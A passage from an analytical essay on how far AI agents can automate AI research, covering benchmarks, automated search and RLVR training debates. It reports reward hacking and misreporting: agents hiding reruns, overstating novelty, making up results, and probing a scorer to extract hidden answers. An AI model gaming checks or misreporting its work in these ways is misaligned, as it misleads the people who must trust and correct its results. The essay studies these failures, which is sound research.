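Fable 5's final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the results, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups described in detail supposedly new techniques that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work that the techniques came from. Owen and Bye call this probable reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. They leave open how much of it was deliberate and how much was confusion.

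Other testers have had similar trouble with Sol. OpenAI acknowledges in its safety report that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and made up research results (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated. Counting cheating as failure, METR estimated that Sol succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person about 11 hours. Counting it as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. METR considered neither figure a sound measurement.

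In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents started with claims that would have been easier to publish and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. At one point a second experiment seemed to give the TabPFN agent a positive result after all, but the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. Subagents, the helper copies that carry out parts of the work, invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had been instructed to check their work, caught every case. Sol also behaved well in its TabPFN run, where it wrote down its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result.

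The same model was therefore honest in one test and misleading in another. One plausible reason is that InnovationEval required a higher score on a fixed measure, which repeated runs can produce, while the NeurIPS instructions allowed a negative result. If dishonesty means that people have to repeat the experiments to check every claimed improvement, a company with thousands of agents gains much less from them than their output would suggest.

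### How often agents find something new

Despite all these failures, agents might still produce something new occasionally, which might be enough if they can make many attempts. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) provide some evidence in *ResearchGym*, where they ran the same tasks several times. They started with a list of 1,387 papers and chose five that had won recognition at major conferences in 2025. For each one, they kept the data, the existing methods and the scoring software, but removed the new method from the code. An agent then had up to 24 hours on a single GPU to beat the existing methods. When the team put a paper's own method back, it closely reproduced the published scores, which showed that the tasks were solvable.

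An agent using GPT-5 made three attempts at each of the five tasks and beat the existing methods in only one of the 15 runs. That run, on a task from a paper about explaining predictions for data that change over time, also beat the human authors' solution. The agent completed about a quarter of the benchmark's 39 smaller tasks. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable.

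The agent succeeded once in three attempts at one task and never in 12 attempts at the other four, so repetition may help only on some problems. If its overall success rate of one in 15 applied to every task, a company could run each project ten times and have about a 50% chance of at least one success. These runs also cost only roughly $10 to $20 each for the use of the model, and the scoring software immediately showed which had worked. Repeating a project like InnovationEval's would cost thousands of dollars each time, and someone would have to check whether the improvement was real.

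Garikaparthi and colleagues describe failures similar to those in the shadow evaluations. Their agents were impatient, managed time badly and put too much confidence in weak hypotheses. They also had trouble running several experiments at once, and their scores stopped improving after about nine hours. These agents used much older models than the shadow evaluations did, so some weaknesses seem to have persisted across several model generations.

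*InnoGym* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures originality separately from performance. Its 18 engineering and scientific problems all have room for better solutions. A solution's performance gain is its score minus the best known score, and its novelty is its distance from the most similar known solution, as judged by an AI model. Some agents came up with approaches quite unlike the known ones but couldn't get them to work well enough to gain much. The problems are public and date from 2018 to 2024, so models may have seen solutions in training, which makes InnoGym weak evidence about unseen questions. It does show that a new approach can fail because it is poorly executed, as also happened with SDPO.

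Mathematics has clearer examples of AI answering open questions. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, from 1995, helps limit the share of findings that are false alarms when researchers test thousands of hypotheses at once. Its inventors proved that it works for independent data, and statisticians had long assumed that it also works for two-sided tests on correlated, normally distributed data. Edgar Dobriban, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, used GPT-5.6 Sol Pro to disprove this. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly disproves a 30-year-old statistics conjecture in 90 minutes* reports that the model found a case in which the share of false alarms is 0.104, above the 0.1 limit that the procedure should enforce. GPT-5.5 had failed after about 20 hours of work with several agents.

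The model could not have memorised this answer, because none was known. Dobriban thought that it had combined known methods in an unusual way, and found the result "not especially surprising". That would make the result a combination of existing ideas, like SDPO. It is also a single announced success, and people rarely announce the open problems on which a model made no progress. But if Sol failed in InnovationEval only because it can't go beyond its training data, it should have failed here too.

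The two tasks differ in ways unrelated to novelty. In the statistics task, a person had already chosen the question and stated it exactly. Once the model proposed a counterexample, Dobriban could check it by proof and simulation, without a long series of uncertain experiments. In InnovationEval, the agent had to decide which ideas deserved an expensive training run, and the results were noisy enough to mislead it or to let it mislead others.

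Agents probably still do somewhat worse on unfamiliar questions. The Autonomous Policy Evaluation project at the University of Zurich has agents write economics papers on the effects of policies and enters them in a tournament against papers by people. The agents' papers do better on subjects that the economics literature already covers heavily, while the human papers show no such pattern. An AI model judges the tournament and may be biased towards familiar subjects, but that bias should have helped the human papers on those subjects too. Agents may therefore rely more than people do on a large body of similar work. This is only a correlation, though, and none of the papers involve AI research.

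Kirgis and colleagues disagreed about what had gone wrong in the shadow evaluations. Some thought the agents lacked creativity, because they couldn't think of a new approach once their first ideas had failed. Others thought the agents had settled on an early conclusion and could no longer take in evidence against it. The first explanation is close to what sceptics mean by a failure to generalise. If the second is right, handing only the data to a fresh copy of the model might fix the problem. The agents could start such copies and routinely did so for other work, but they rarely used them to begin again.

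Length alone is an unlikely explanation. In earlier work, some of the same researchers had a similar agent build and publish an iPhone app without help. Building an app is also a long project, but many people have written about how to do it, and the developer can see whether the app runs. Kirgis and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a complicated board game 30 times, with a notepad for recording lessons, and didn't improve. This looks more like a failure to learn something unfamiliar. GPT-6 Astra has since done very well on the short games of ARC-AGI-3, but nobody has given it an unpublished research question and a week to work on it.

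## What agents achieve by searching over known ideas with a measurable goal

The agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer, and they mostly did this badly. Agents do much better when a person has fixed the goal and a program can score every attempt. They can then try a change, keep it if the score improves, and repeat hundreds of times. This automated search is the most direct test of the claim that known ideas can advance AI research if a company tries enough of them.

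### A training script and a five-minute test

The simplest example is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. It lets a coding agent experiment with the program that trains a small language model. programmerraja, in *Autoresearch*, a guide to the code, describes a cycle that goes roughly like this:

1. The agent reads instructions that a person has written.
2. It thinks of a change, such as giving the network ten layers.
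3. It edits the training script and saves the new version.
4. It runs the script, which trains the model for five minutes.
5. It reads the score.
6. If the score improved, the change stays and the next experiment builds on it. If not, the agent restores the previous version.

The score measures how well the model predicts text that it did not train on:

bits per byte = −(sum of log₂ p over all tokens) ÷ (number of bytes of text)

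As before, p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower score is better. Dividing by bytes keeps the score comparable if the agent changes the number of different tokens the model uses. The agent runs about twelve experiments an hour, or roughly a hundred a night.

adlrocha, in *Auto-research*, describes a session of ten and a half hours on one GPU that improved the score by 2.82%. The biggest gain came from halving the batch size, which is the amount of data the model processes before each update of its parameters. The agent also changed the network's depth and a setting for how the model represents the positions of words. These changes are standard practice. Halving the batch size may also have helped partly because it fits more updates into five minutes, which would matter less in a longer run.

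The agent also added regularisation, a common technique that discourages extreme values, to a group of parameters that the developers had left without it. Skilled people had worked on this code for months without fixing the omission. The fix needed no new idea, but a program that only varied the existing settings would probably not have found it.

Karpathy also left the agent running for about two days. According to Mentat's *autoresearch*, the agent made hundreds of edits and kept about twenty, mostly small changes to the architecture and a corrected optimiser setting. The website vibecodehq reports that the gains added up and all carried over from the 12-layer model to a 24-layer one. Both are second-hand accounts by enthusiasts, and a 24-layer model of this kind is tiny compared with a commercial one. Still, the agent seems to have found real improvements in code that an expert had already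 tuned by hand.

### Faster parts and faster training

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) searches in a similar way but keeps a collection of programs. A language model proposes changes to promising programs, an automatic test scores the results, and the best ones become starting points for further changes. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) notes that AlphaEvolve has sped up the training of the language models it is built on.

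Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made an important kernel 23% faster, which reduced the total training time of its Gemini models by 1%. The kernel must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time, so by Amdahl's law even an infinitely fast version would have made training only about 5% faster. A 1% saving on a very expensive training run is worth a lot of money, but a company would need many such gains to speed up its research noticeably.

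The kernel result is ordinary optimisation, but AlphaEvolve has also found a new mathematical method. It multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, whereas applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. A search that starts from known programs can therefore produce a new result, at least when a computer can check the answer exactly.

Anthropic reports much larger gains on a whole program. It gives its models code that trains a small language model and asks them to make the code faster. The speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. This doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast, because a speed-up depends on how slow the original code was, and the company's engineers have already spent years optimising the code they use for large models. Most ways of speeding up training code are well known,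 so the task mainly tests whether a model can apply and combine them.

These results suggest that the best-known early comparison between agents and people is out of date. In RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from 2024, agents beat human experts when both had little time, but people gained more from extra time. The 2024 agents seemed to run out of useful things to try. In Anthropic's more recent experiments, described below, agents kept improving their results for days.

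Agents can now use more time partly because they have better memory. Tam and colleagues compared ways of recording past attempts, using three models on machine learning competitions and GPU kernels. The best method kept a short note on each attempt and let the agent reopen the full record of any of them. In all six combinations of model and benchmark, it beat a harness that dropped the oldest attempts, by 8.6% on average. A single running summary gained only 0.3%, so agents that search for a long time apparently need to know exactly what they tried.

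### Learning from a weaker teacher

Anthropic has also tested automated search on problems its own safety researchers care about. It announced the first of these studies in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026). In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to work out how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker model that makes many mistakes. The problem stands in for a future one where people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

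The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. In an invented example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student reaches 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the method recovers (75 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.75 of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

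The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 within five days. The agents worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

The comparison somewhat favours the agents. The two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could develop their own and submit as many solutions as they liked for scoring. Because the agents repeatedly saw their scores on the test data, some of the 0.97 may come from fitting that particular test. But the difference is so large that the agents almost certainly found something better than what the researchers had.

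One of the best methods, which recovered 0.93, shows what kind of discoveries these were. It works in three stages:

1. It looks inside the strong model for a pattern that separates better replies from worse ones and stays consistent when the two replies swap places.
2. It trains the strong model mainly on examples where this pattern agrees with the weak teacher.
3. It then tries small random changes to the model's parameters and moves towards those that make its predictions more confident and more consistent under swapping.

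The first stage uses an existing technique called contrast-consistent search, and the third uses evolution strategies, which are well established. The method is therefore a combination in the sense used earlier, and most of the other methods that Wen and colleagues describe also consist of familiar parts. They call some of the ideas "alien", but even their example of an alien idea relies on standard statistical tools. Wen and colleagues had expected some of the successful directions to fail, so it was useful that the agents tried them, even without much originality.

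The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. On maths problems, the most common answer was often correct, so they could use it and ignore the weak teacher. On coding problems, they ran the programs to see which worked. They also extracted hidden answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and checking how the score changed. An agent searching for a higher score can't always distinguish a good method from a flaw in the test, and may exploit the flaw even when it can, so somebody has to find these flaws before trusting the results.

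### Ten alignment failures and 28 human researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied automated search to ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. The agents shared their results and could train the model for about 30 minutes per attempt.

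Each failure had three to five benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the distance to a perfect result that it covered, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores. For example, a method that covers 80% of the distance on two benchmarks and 10% on a third scores (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 40% overall, compared with 57% under an ordinary average. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall, so the agents couldn't succeed by doing well on only some of them.

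For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human ideas closed 20%.

However, the people had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and reported the best. The agents could therefore learn from failed attempts, and picking the best of so many scores favours lucky ones, as with the repeated runs in InnovationEval. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both advantages and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

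The deception example suggests that feedback mattered more than having a better idea. The best human proposal and the agents' best method both relied on training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as without it, and they differed mainly in the details. When Chen and colleagues gave new agents a human idea to start from, those agents did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. This is good evidence that agents can supply ordinary ideas on a problem that people have already defined.

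The agents relied heavily on existing work. For flattery, 98% of their methods followed one published approach, in which the model trains on its own answers that don't flatter the user. For power-seeking, 95% used another standard approach, which trains the model to prefer one answer over another. In one run without the literature review, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%, although a single run isn't reliable evidence. This fits the case for memorised knowledge well, because the agents succeeded by trying known methods quickly and adjusting them to the task.

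Chen and colleagues also tried forcing the agents to be more original by having an AI judge reject methods that weren't novel enough. Benchmark scores were as good or better. In open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the more original method did much better on power-seeking but worse on flattery. Originality sometimes helped, but the agents didn't need it to make progress.

### How much variety helps

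A search over known ideas can still fail if every agent tries the same few. This happened when Wen and colleagues let their nine agents choose their own directions. Most soon settled on the same few approaches, such as having a model train on its own predictions. The agents improved faster and ended with a better result when each started with a different rough direction. More detailed guidance made things worse. A long list of specific ideas written in advance, also by Claude, was again too repetitive, and many ideas that sounded good didn't work.

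*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this question, covering about 11,000 agent runs, according to an online summary. It examined how agents approached MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. Agents that considered a wider range of ideas tended to do better.

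That correlation might exist only because better models produce both more varied ideas and better code. So Audran-Reiss and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they changed how varied the ideas were, and agents with more varied ideas did better. Part of the benefit seems to be that an agent planning to use several kinds of model can still submit one if it can't get another to work, which would help even if none of the ideas were new.

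Zou, Lam and colleagues (2025) found a similar correlation in *FML-bench*, which covers eight basic machine learning problems. Agents that explored more widely tended to improve their results more. They measured exploration by turning each version of an agent's code into a list of numbers, so that similar programs were close together, and taking the versions' average distance from their centre.

Chen and colleagues found no such relationship. Variety stayed flat or fell slightly during their runs while the scores kept rising. This may be because the literature already contained a good approach to each alignment failure, so the agents gained more from refining it than from trying others. Variety probably matters most when nobody knows which existing method will work.

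Feasible research ideas can also be unoriginal. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) compares several ways of generating research ideas with AI. The systems designed to carry out a whole research project produced the most feasible ideas, but one of them, The AI Scientist running on GPT-5.4, also produced the least original. This may suit a company that wants many small improvements, because it has no use for ideas that an agent can't implement.

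### Whether the gains hold outside the score

Both Anthropic studies tested their methods on new data, because a method that only raises the score it was designed to raise is useless to a company. Agents had developed two methods for chatbot replies, which Wen and colleagues then applied to maths and code. The best one worked on both, although it recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and only 0.47 on code, according to a third-party summary, *Autonomous Claude Researchers Unlock Near-Full Model Potential in Lab*. The other method worked on maths but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were poor there.

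Chen and colleagues' results look more reassuring. For all ten failures, the top method beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

But the methods may have weakened the models' ability to follow instructions, which fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The methods passed the check for side effects because each drop was within the margin of error, but that check could only detect a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Ten declines out of ten are unlikely to be chance, and a company would be unlikely to accept losses of that size in a product.

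*AutoDataBench* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a stricter test, in which seven leading models tried to improve the data used to train small models while the training method stayed fixed. The agents saw their score on one set of tests after each attempt, but a second set stayed hidden. In the table, the baseline for the first two tasks is a model trained on randomly chosen data, and for the third it is the model before any further training. The last column gives the range of the seven models' average scores.

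| Task | Tests | Baseline | Human expert | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing data on how to use software tools | Visible | 70.5 | 81.7 | 80.8–82.0 |
| | Hidden | 55.2 | 60.2 | 57.3–59.4 |
| Choosing data for a search model | Visible | 34.4 | 40.6 | 36.2–40.5 |
| | Hidden | 31.1 | 34.8 | 26.2–30.2 |
| Teaching a model new facts | Visible | 39.1 | 48.4 | 48.4–60.6 |
| | Hidden | 47.8 | 48.6 | 47.2–50.4 |

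On the first task, the agents nearly matched the expert, and part of the gain carried over to the hidden tests. On the third, most agents taught the model more new facts than the expert did, and the hidden tests showed that the model forgot little of what it already knew.

The worrying case is the search model, which has to find passages that answer a question. The agents chose its training examples, including passages that look relevant but aren't. Every agent improved the visible score but ended up below the random baseline on the hidden tests. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best visible score and the worst hidden one. The human expert improved both, so it was possible to raise the visible score without lowering the hidden one.

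Different baselines probably explain part of why the gains held up in Chen and colleagues' study but not in Yuan and colleagues'. Using several benchmarks can't be the whole explanation, because the search task also had five visible datasets. Chen and colleagues compared their methods with a model that had received no training against the failure, which is easy to beat. If Yuan and colleagues had used a similar baseline, their agents would almost certainly have looked better on the hidden tests. Chen and colleagues' results on unseen benchmarks are therefore good evidence that the agents' methods have a real effect, but weaker evidence that they are better than a simple alternative.

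The agents did show some understanding of what they were doing. In separate runs, Yuan and colleagues asked two of the models to predict each score before training. Once the models had seen the results of their first attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol's predictions for the search task were off by an average of only 0.64 points, and Kimi-3's by 1.55. Blind trial and error would be unlikely to produce such accurate predictions. But the agents predicted only the visible score, and a model can do that well without being able to predict how its changes affect anything else.

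### Where cheap, trustworthy scores run out

Automated search works best on parts of AI research where a test is quick and a better score nearly always means a better result. Making code faster is again the clearest example. Tuning a small model is a bit less reliable, and choosing training data is less reliable still. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly finds automation most credible where results are structured, a computer can run them, and someone can check them quickly. Current systems are much weaker at validating results and rejecting bad directions.

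Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing good measures of success. This seems right, and it would leave people with a difficult job. Some failures appear only after an agent has worked for days, so a test that takes minutes can't detect them. Some research problems are so new that they have no benchmark. Designing a score for such a problem means deciding what counts as progress, which is close to choosing a research direction.

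The other limit is that methods that work on small models may not work at scale. Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' better methods, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap on small models, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could have been noise. The method required the strong model to have clear preferences of its own, and these were too weak on the company's data. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured the preferences badly and that a better version might work. This was a single attempt, so it doesn't show how often such methods fail at scale.

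In a later, more successful experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours and raised the early version's alignment score to 65% using only about 2,400 examples. The version that Anthropic released after full training scored 72%. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of test that produced these scores, so the released model may be further ahead than they suggest.

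Searching on small models can also miss ideas that work only on large ones, like those Forethought's interviewees described. In Wen and colleagues' study, methods based on reinforcement learning mostly failed on the small models, but they may work on larger ones.

A company can reduce both problems by repeating the best experiments on larger models, but this quickly becomes expensive. Suppose an agent finds twenty improvements with five-minute tests, and the company wants to check each one in a run that uses a thousand times as much computing power. Each run would take about three and a half days on the same chip. The company could check all twenty changes in one run, but if the result was disappointing, it would need more large runs to find out which changes were at fault. At that stage, computing power limits progress much more than the number of agents proposing ideas.

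## Whether more training can make new research problems familiar

Agents search well when they have a scored task, and developers can produce such tasks in bulk. If a company keeps training its models on tasks that resemble its latest research problems, the models may never need to generalise far, because the training distribution grows to cover the work. Training on similar games may have raised ARC scores this way, and Greenblatt's forecast assumes heavy training on research tasks.

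For AI research, the process would go roughly like this:

1. A model writes research tasks, each with data, working starter code and a program that scores attempts.
2. The company runs the tasks and throws out the broken ones.
3. A model attempts the remaining tasks many times, and RLVR makes the steps of its better attempts more likely.
4. The improved model helps to write the next tasks, which can be harder.

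### Generating research tasks without people

In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) automated the writing and checking of tasks. They had GPT-5 list 1,000 machine learning topics, such as spotting anomalies in tables of data. For each topic, GPT-5 proposed a task, and the software looked for a matching dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share data and models. GPT-5 then wrote the starter code and the scoring program and tried the task itself. If something crashed, it either repaired the code or started again. Of the 1,000 topics, 86 had no suitable dataset and 359 never produced a working task, which left 555 working tasks.

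GPT-5 attempted each of these tasks up to 256 times. It improved on the starter code consistently in 32% of them, sometimes in 33%, and never in 35%. A model can therefore write tasks that it can't yet do, which is necessary for the tasks to get harder. But the check established only that a task ran and returned a number, so some of the 35% may be impossible or badly scored, which would make them useless for training.

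Cai and colleagues then trained small open models to predict GPT-5's next step in about 17,000 of its better attempts. This was imitation rather than RLVR, which the researchers name as the natural next stage. The table shows the models' average scores before and after this training on two sets of research tasks that other people wrote.

| Size of model (parameters) | MLGym | MLAgentBench |
|---|---|---|
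| 4 billion | 0.91 → 0.96 | 0.00 → 0.10 |
| 8 billion | 0.89 → 0.97 | 0.04 → 0.22 |
| 14 billion | 0.93 → 0.98 | 0.13 → 0.42 |

The trained models also did about 5% better at tuning the training script of a small language model, a task much like Karpathy's autoresearch.

These gains probably don't come from test tasks repeated in the training data. The training tasks shared no run of eight words with either benchmark. Cai and colleagues also compared the tasks by meaning, which can catch the reworded duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues warned about. On a scale where 1 means identical, only six of the 555 training tasks scored above 0.6 against any test task, and none above 0.7. But the training tasks used MLGym's format, so the MLAgentBench results are better evidence of transfer, although they varied a lot between runs.

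The models seem to have learned better working habits. Before training, they often repeated the same useless edit until they ran out of turns. Afterwards they tried something else, and their most common failure was handing in work in the wrong format. Habits like these are useful on almost any topic, so it makes sense that they carried over. They might also have helped the agents in InnovationEval, which struggled to get a known method working. It is less clear whether such training improves judgement, because every task came with a goal and a score.

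The small models also had a much stronger model to imitate. A company at the frontier has no such model, so it has to rely more on RLVR. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches models anything new.

### Counting successes in many attempts

The dispute is mostly about a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

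pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems. Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model (one that has not yet had RLVR) solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. RLVR raises the first figure to 80% but lowers the second to zero, so pass@1 rises from 16% to 40%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves the first and has an 87% chance of solving the second, so its pass@100 is about 93%, while the trained model's is 50%.

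Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and image-based problems. RLVR models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than its RLVR version when each had 128 attempts.

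Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 very hard problems that it had answered correctly, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They also measured how likely the base model was to write the RLVR model's answers, and found that most were already likely. They concluded that RLVR had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, without expanding the range of problems they could solve. Training a small model on a stronger model's reasoning did expand that range, which fits the gains from imitating GPT-5.

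If this also holds for research, practice on generated tasks would make a model more reliable at work it could already do occasionally, but would not enable it to do new kinds of work.

### Replies and newer results

The best-known reply, from the ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) project, is that RLVR models pull ahead if they train for longer. Longer training on the same problems doesn't seem to be enough. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on one set of mathematics problems for 20 epochs. Between the fifth epoch and the twentieth, pass@1 on two other benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Training on a steady supply of new tasks, which could be generated automatically, might give a different result.

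Chen, Zheng and colleagues also explain why pass@256 is a misleading test for new abilities. RLVR often gives a model eight attempts at each training problem. If one succeeds, the model's chance of success per attempt is probably around 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at nearly 100%. More practice on that problem can't raise the figure, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so make it less likely to solve other problems. Pass@256 has room to improve only on problems where all eight attempts fail. When the researchers trained the model only on those problems, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

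They also found that after ordinary RLVR, the model could solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row, although it could no longer solve a larger number that the base model had solved. This is inconclusive evidence that RLVR can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of these problems occasionally.

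Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, tries to settle the question with a theorem. In Liu's model of training, a language model has a fixed list of strategies and picks each with some probability. Suppose algebra solves six problems out of ten, geometry solves the other four, and the model picks each strategy half the time. It succeeds on 50% of attempts. If RLVR makes it pick algebra 90% of the time, it succeeds on 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%, but its chance of solving each geometry problem falls from 50% to 10%. Liu proves that if each strategy solves at least one problem that no other strategy can, any gain in pass@1 (the average success rate on a single attempt) lowers the model's chance of solving at least one problem.

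The condition matters because, as Liu also shows, a model can move towards a strategy that works nearly everywhere and lose nothing. A bigger problem is that Liu assumes reinforcement learning neither adds strategies nor improves the language model's skill at carrying out existing ones. The theorem explains why choosing among existing strategies involves a trade-off, but Liu's broader claim that reinforcement learning cannot widen what a model can solve largely follows from these assumptions.

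*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR does widen the range of problems a model can solve, by improving the small steps from which it builds long solutions. If a base model gets each step right 60% of the time, it finishes a 20-step problem about once in 27,000 attempts. It would almost certainly fail a test with 256 attempts, and the problem would be counted as unsolvable. If training raises the figure to 95% per step, the model finishes the problem 36% of the time. For a company, what matters is that the model now solves a problem it practically never solved before, even if one could say it has learned nothing new because it could already do every step.

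The question is still open. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), from October, describes the debate over whether RLVR teaches new abilities as unresolved.

### What this means for research tasks

Pass@256 suits mathematics problems, where another attempt is cheap and a program can check the answer. In research, each attempt may cost thousands of dollars. If a model completes some kind of project 1% of the time, its pass@256 is already 92%, so training can add at most 8 percentage points. But raising the success rate to 50% would reduce the average number of attempts needed from 100 to two. Even if Yue and colleagues are completely right, RLVR could make some projects routine that nobody would have paid an agent to attempt before.

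But losing variety is a drawback, because agents that search over many ideas often do better when the ideas differ. A model that has narrowed to a few approaches will waste many of its attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends treating three aims separately in training: making reliable solutions more reliable, which is mainly what ordinary RLVR does; keeping rare but useful ones; and discovering new ones.

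Discovery is harder, because a model learns nothing from a problem it always fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on such problems needs some outside structure first. A curriculum provides this by starting with easier problems and working up. A model can write simpler versions of a task, which should help. Research tasks also often have numerical scores, so training can reward one attempt for scoring higher than another even when neither beats the starter code.

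How far any of this training reaches depends on the kind of problem. *OMEGA* (2025), a mathematics benchmark, separates three kinds of generalisation:

- Exploratory generalisation applies a known strategy to new problems.
- Compositional generalisation combines strategies that the model learned separately, such as finding greatest common divisors and finding the roots of polynomials.
- Transformative generalisation needs a different way of thinking. A model might learn to count arrangements of letters by listing cases, then meet a problem that is practical only if it works backwards.

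The three kinds of generalisation in OMEGA correspond closely to applying, combining and inventing methods in research. In all the *ML-AutoResearch* tests, an agent has to improve existing code within a fixed budget. The results mainly show that training helps agents apply methods, and perhaps combine them in simple ways. A research version of OMEGA would involve training a model on some methods separately, then giving it a project that requires using them together.

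### Learning from one project to the next

People also make new problems familiar by working on them. A researcher's fifth project in a field usually goes better than the first, and an agent that improved in the same way would need less training in advance.

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, tested this with five leading agents on series of related 30-minute machine learning tasks, such as forecasting electricity use at different sites. They compared agents that kept their files, conversation and results from earlier tasks with agents that started each task afresh. The models' parameters stayed fixed, so the agents could learn only from what they had kept.

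One of their measures rewards finding good solutions early by averaging the best score so far over the whole 30-minute period. If an agent scores 0 until it finds an 80-point solution after 6 minutes, and never improves on it, its average is 80 × 24 ÷ 30 = 64. If it finds the same solution after 15 minutes, its average is 40, although its final score is the same.

| Agent's model | Gain in the average over time | Gain in the final result |
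|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

All five agents were quicker with experience, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended up with clearly better solutions. A quarter of the way through, the experienced agents were 24 points ahead on average, but by the end their lead was only 1.2 points. Much of the benefit came from finding a working solution sooner. After Qin and colleagues adjusted for the timing and quality of the first solution, no agent improved faster with experience than without it.

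Experience sometimes made results worse. In a separate experiment, the agents wrote notes on what they had learned, and very specific notes led Sonnet 4.6 to stick with a weaker type of model. The agents in the shadow evaluations had similar trouble giving up early conclusions. For some agents, notes from an unrelated series of tasks improved the final result about as much as relevant notes did.

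The tasks are short and come in series of three to five, and most comparisons use a single pair of runs. The strongest models may have had little room to improve, since they did well without experience. The study is good evidence that stored experience saves time, but weak evidence about what an agent could learn over months.

A company could also train experience into the model's parameters. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) expands small collections of documents into large amounts of varied text and trains a model on the result, which helps it absorb knowledge that it would otherwise learn very inefficiently. In another part of the thesis, a model generates extra training text from a fixed stock of human writing, without help from a stronger model. Applied to a company's archive of experiments, methods like these would help a model learn more from existing results, but they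 can't supply the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

### Whether companies have the right problems to practise on

Daniel Paleka argues in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) that AI companies have little reason to automate other work before AI research, except to earn or raise money. They know what slows their own researchers down and can train models for those tasks. He therefore expects automation to advance more steadily in AI research than in other intellectual work.

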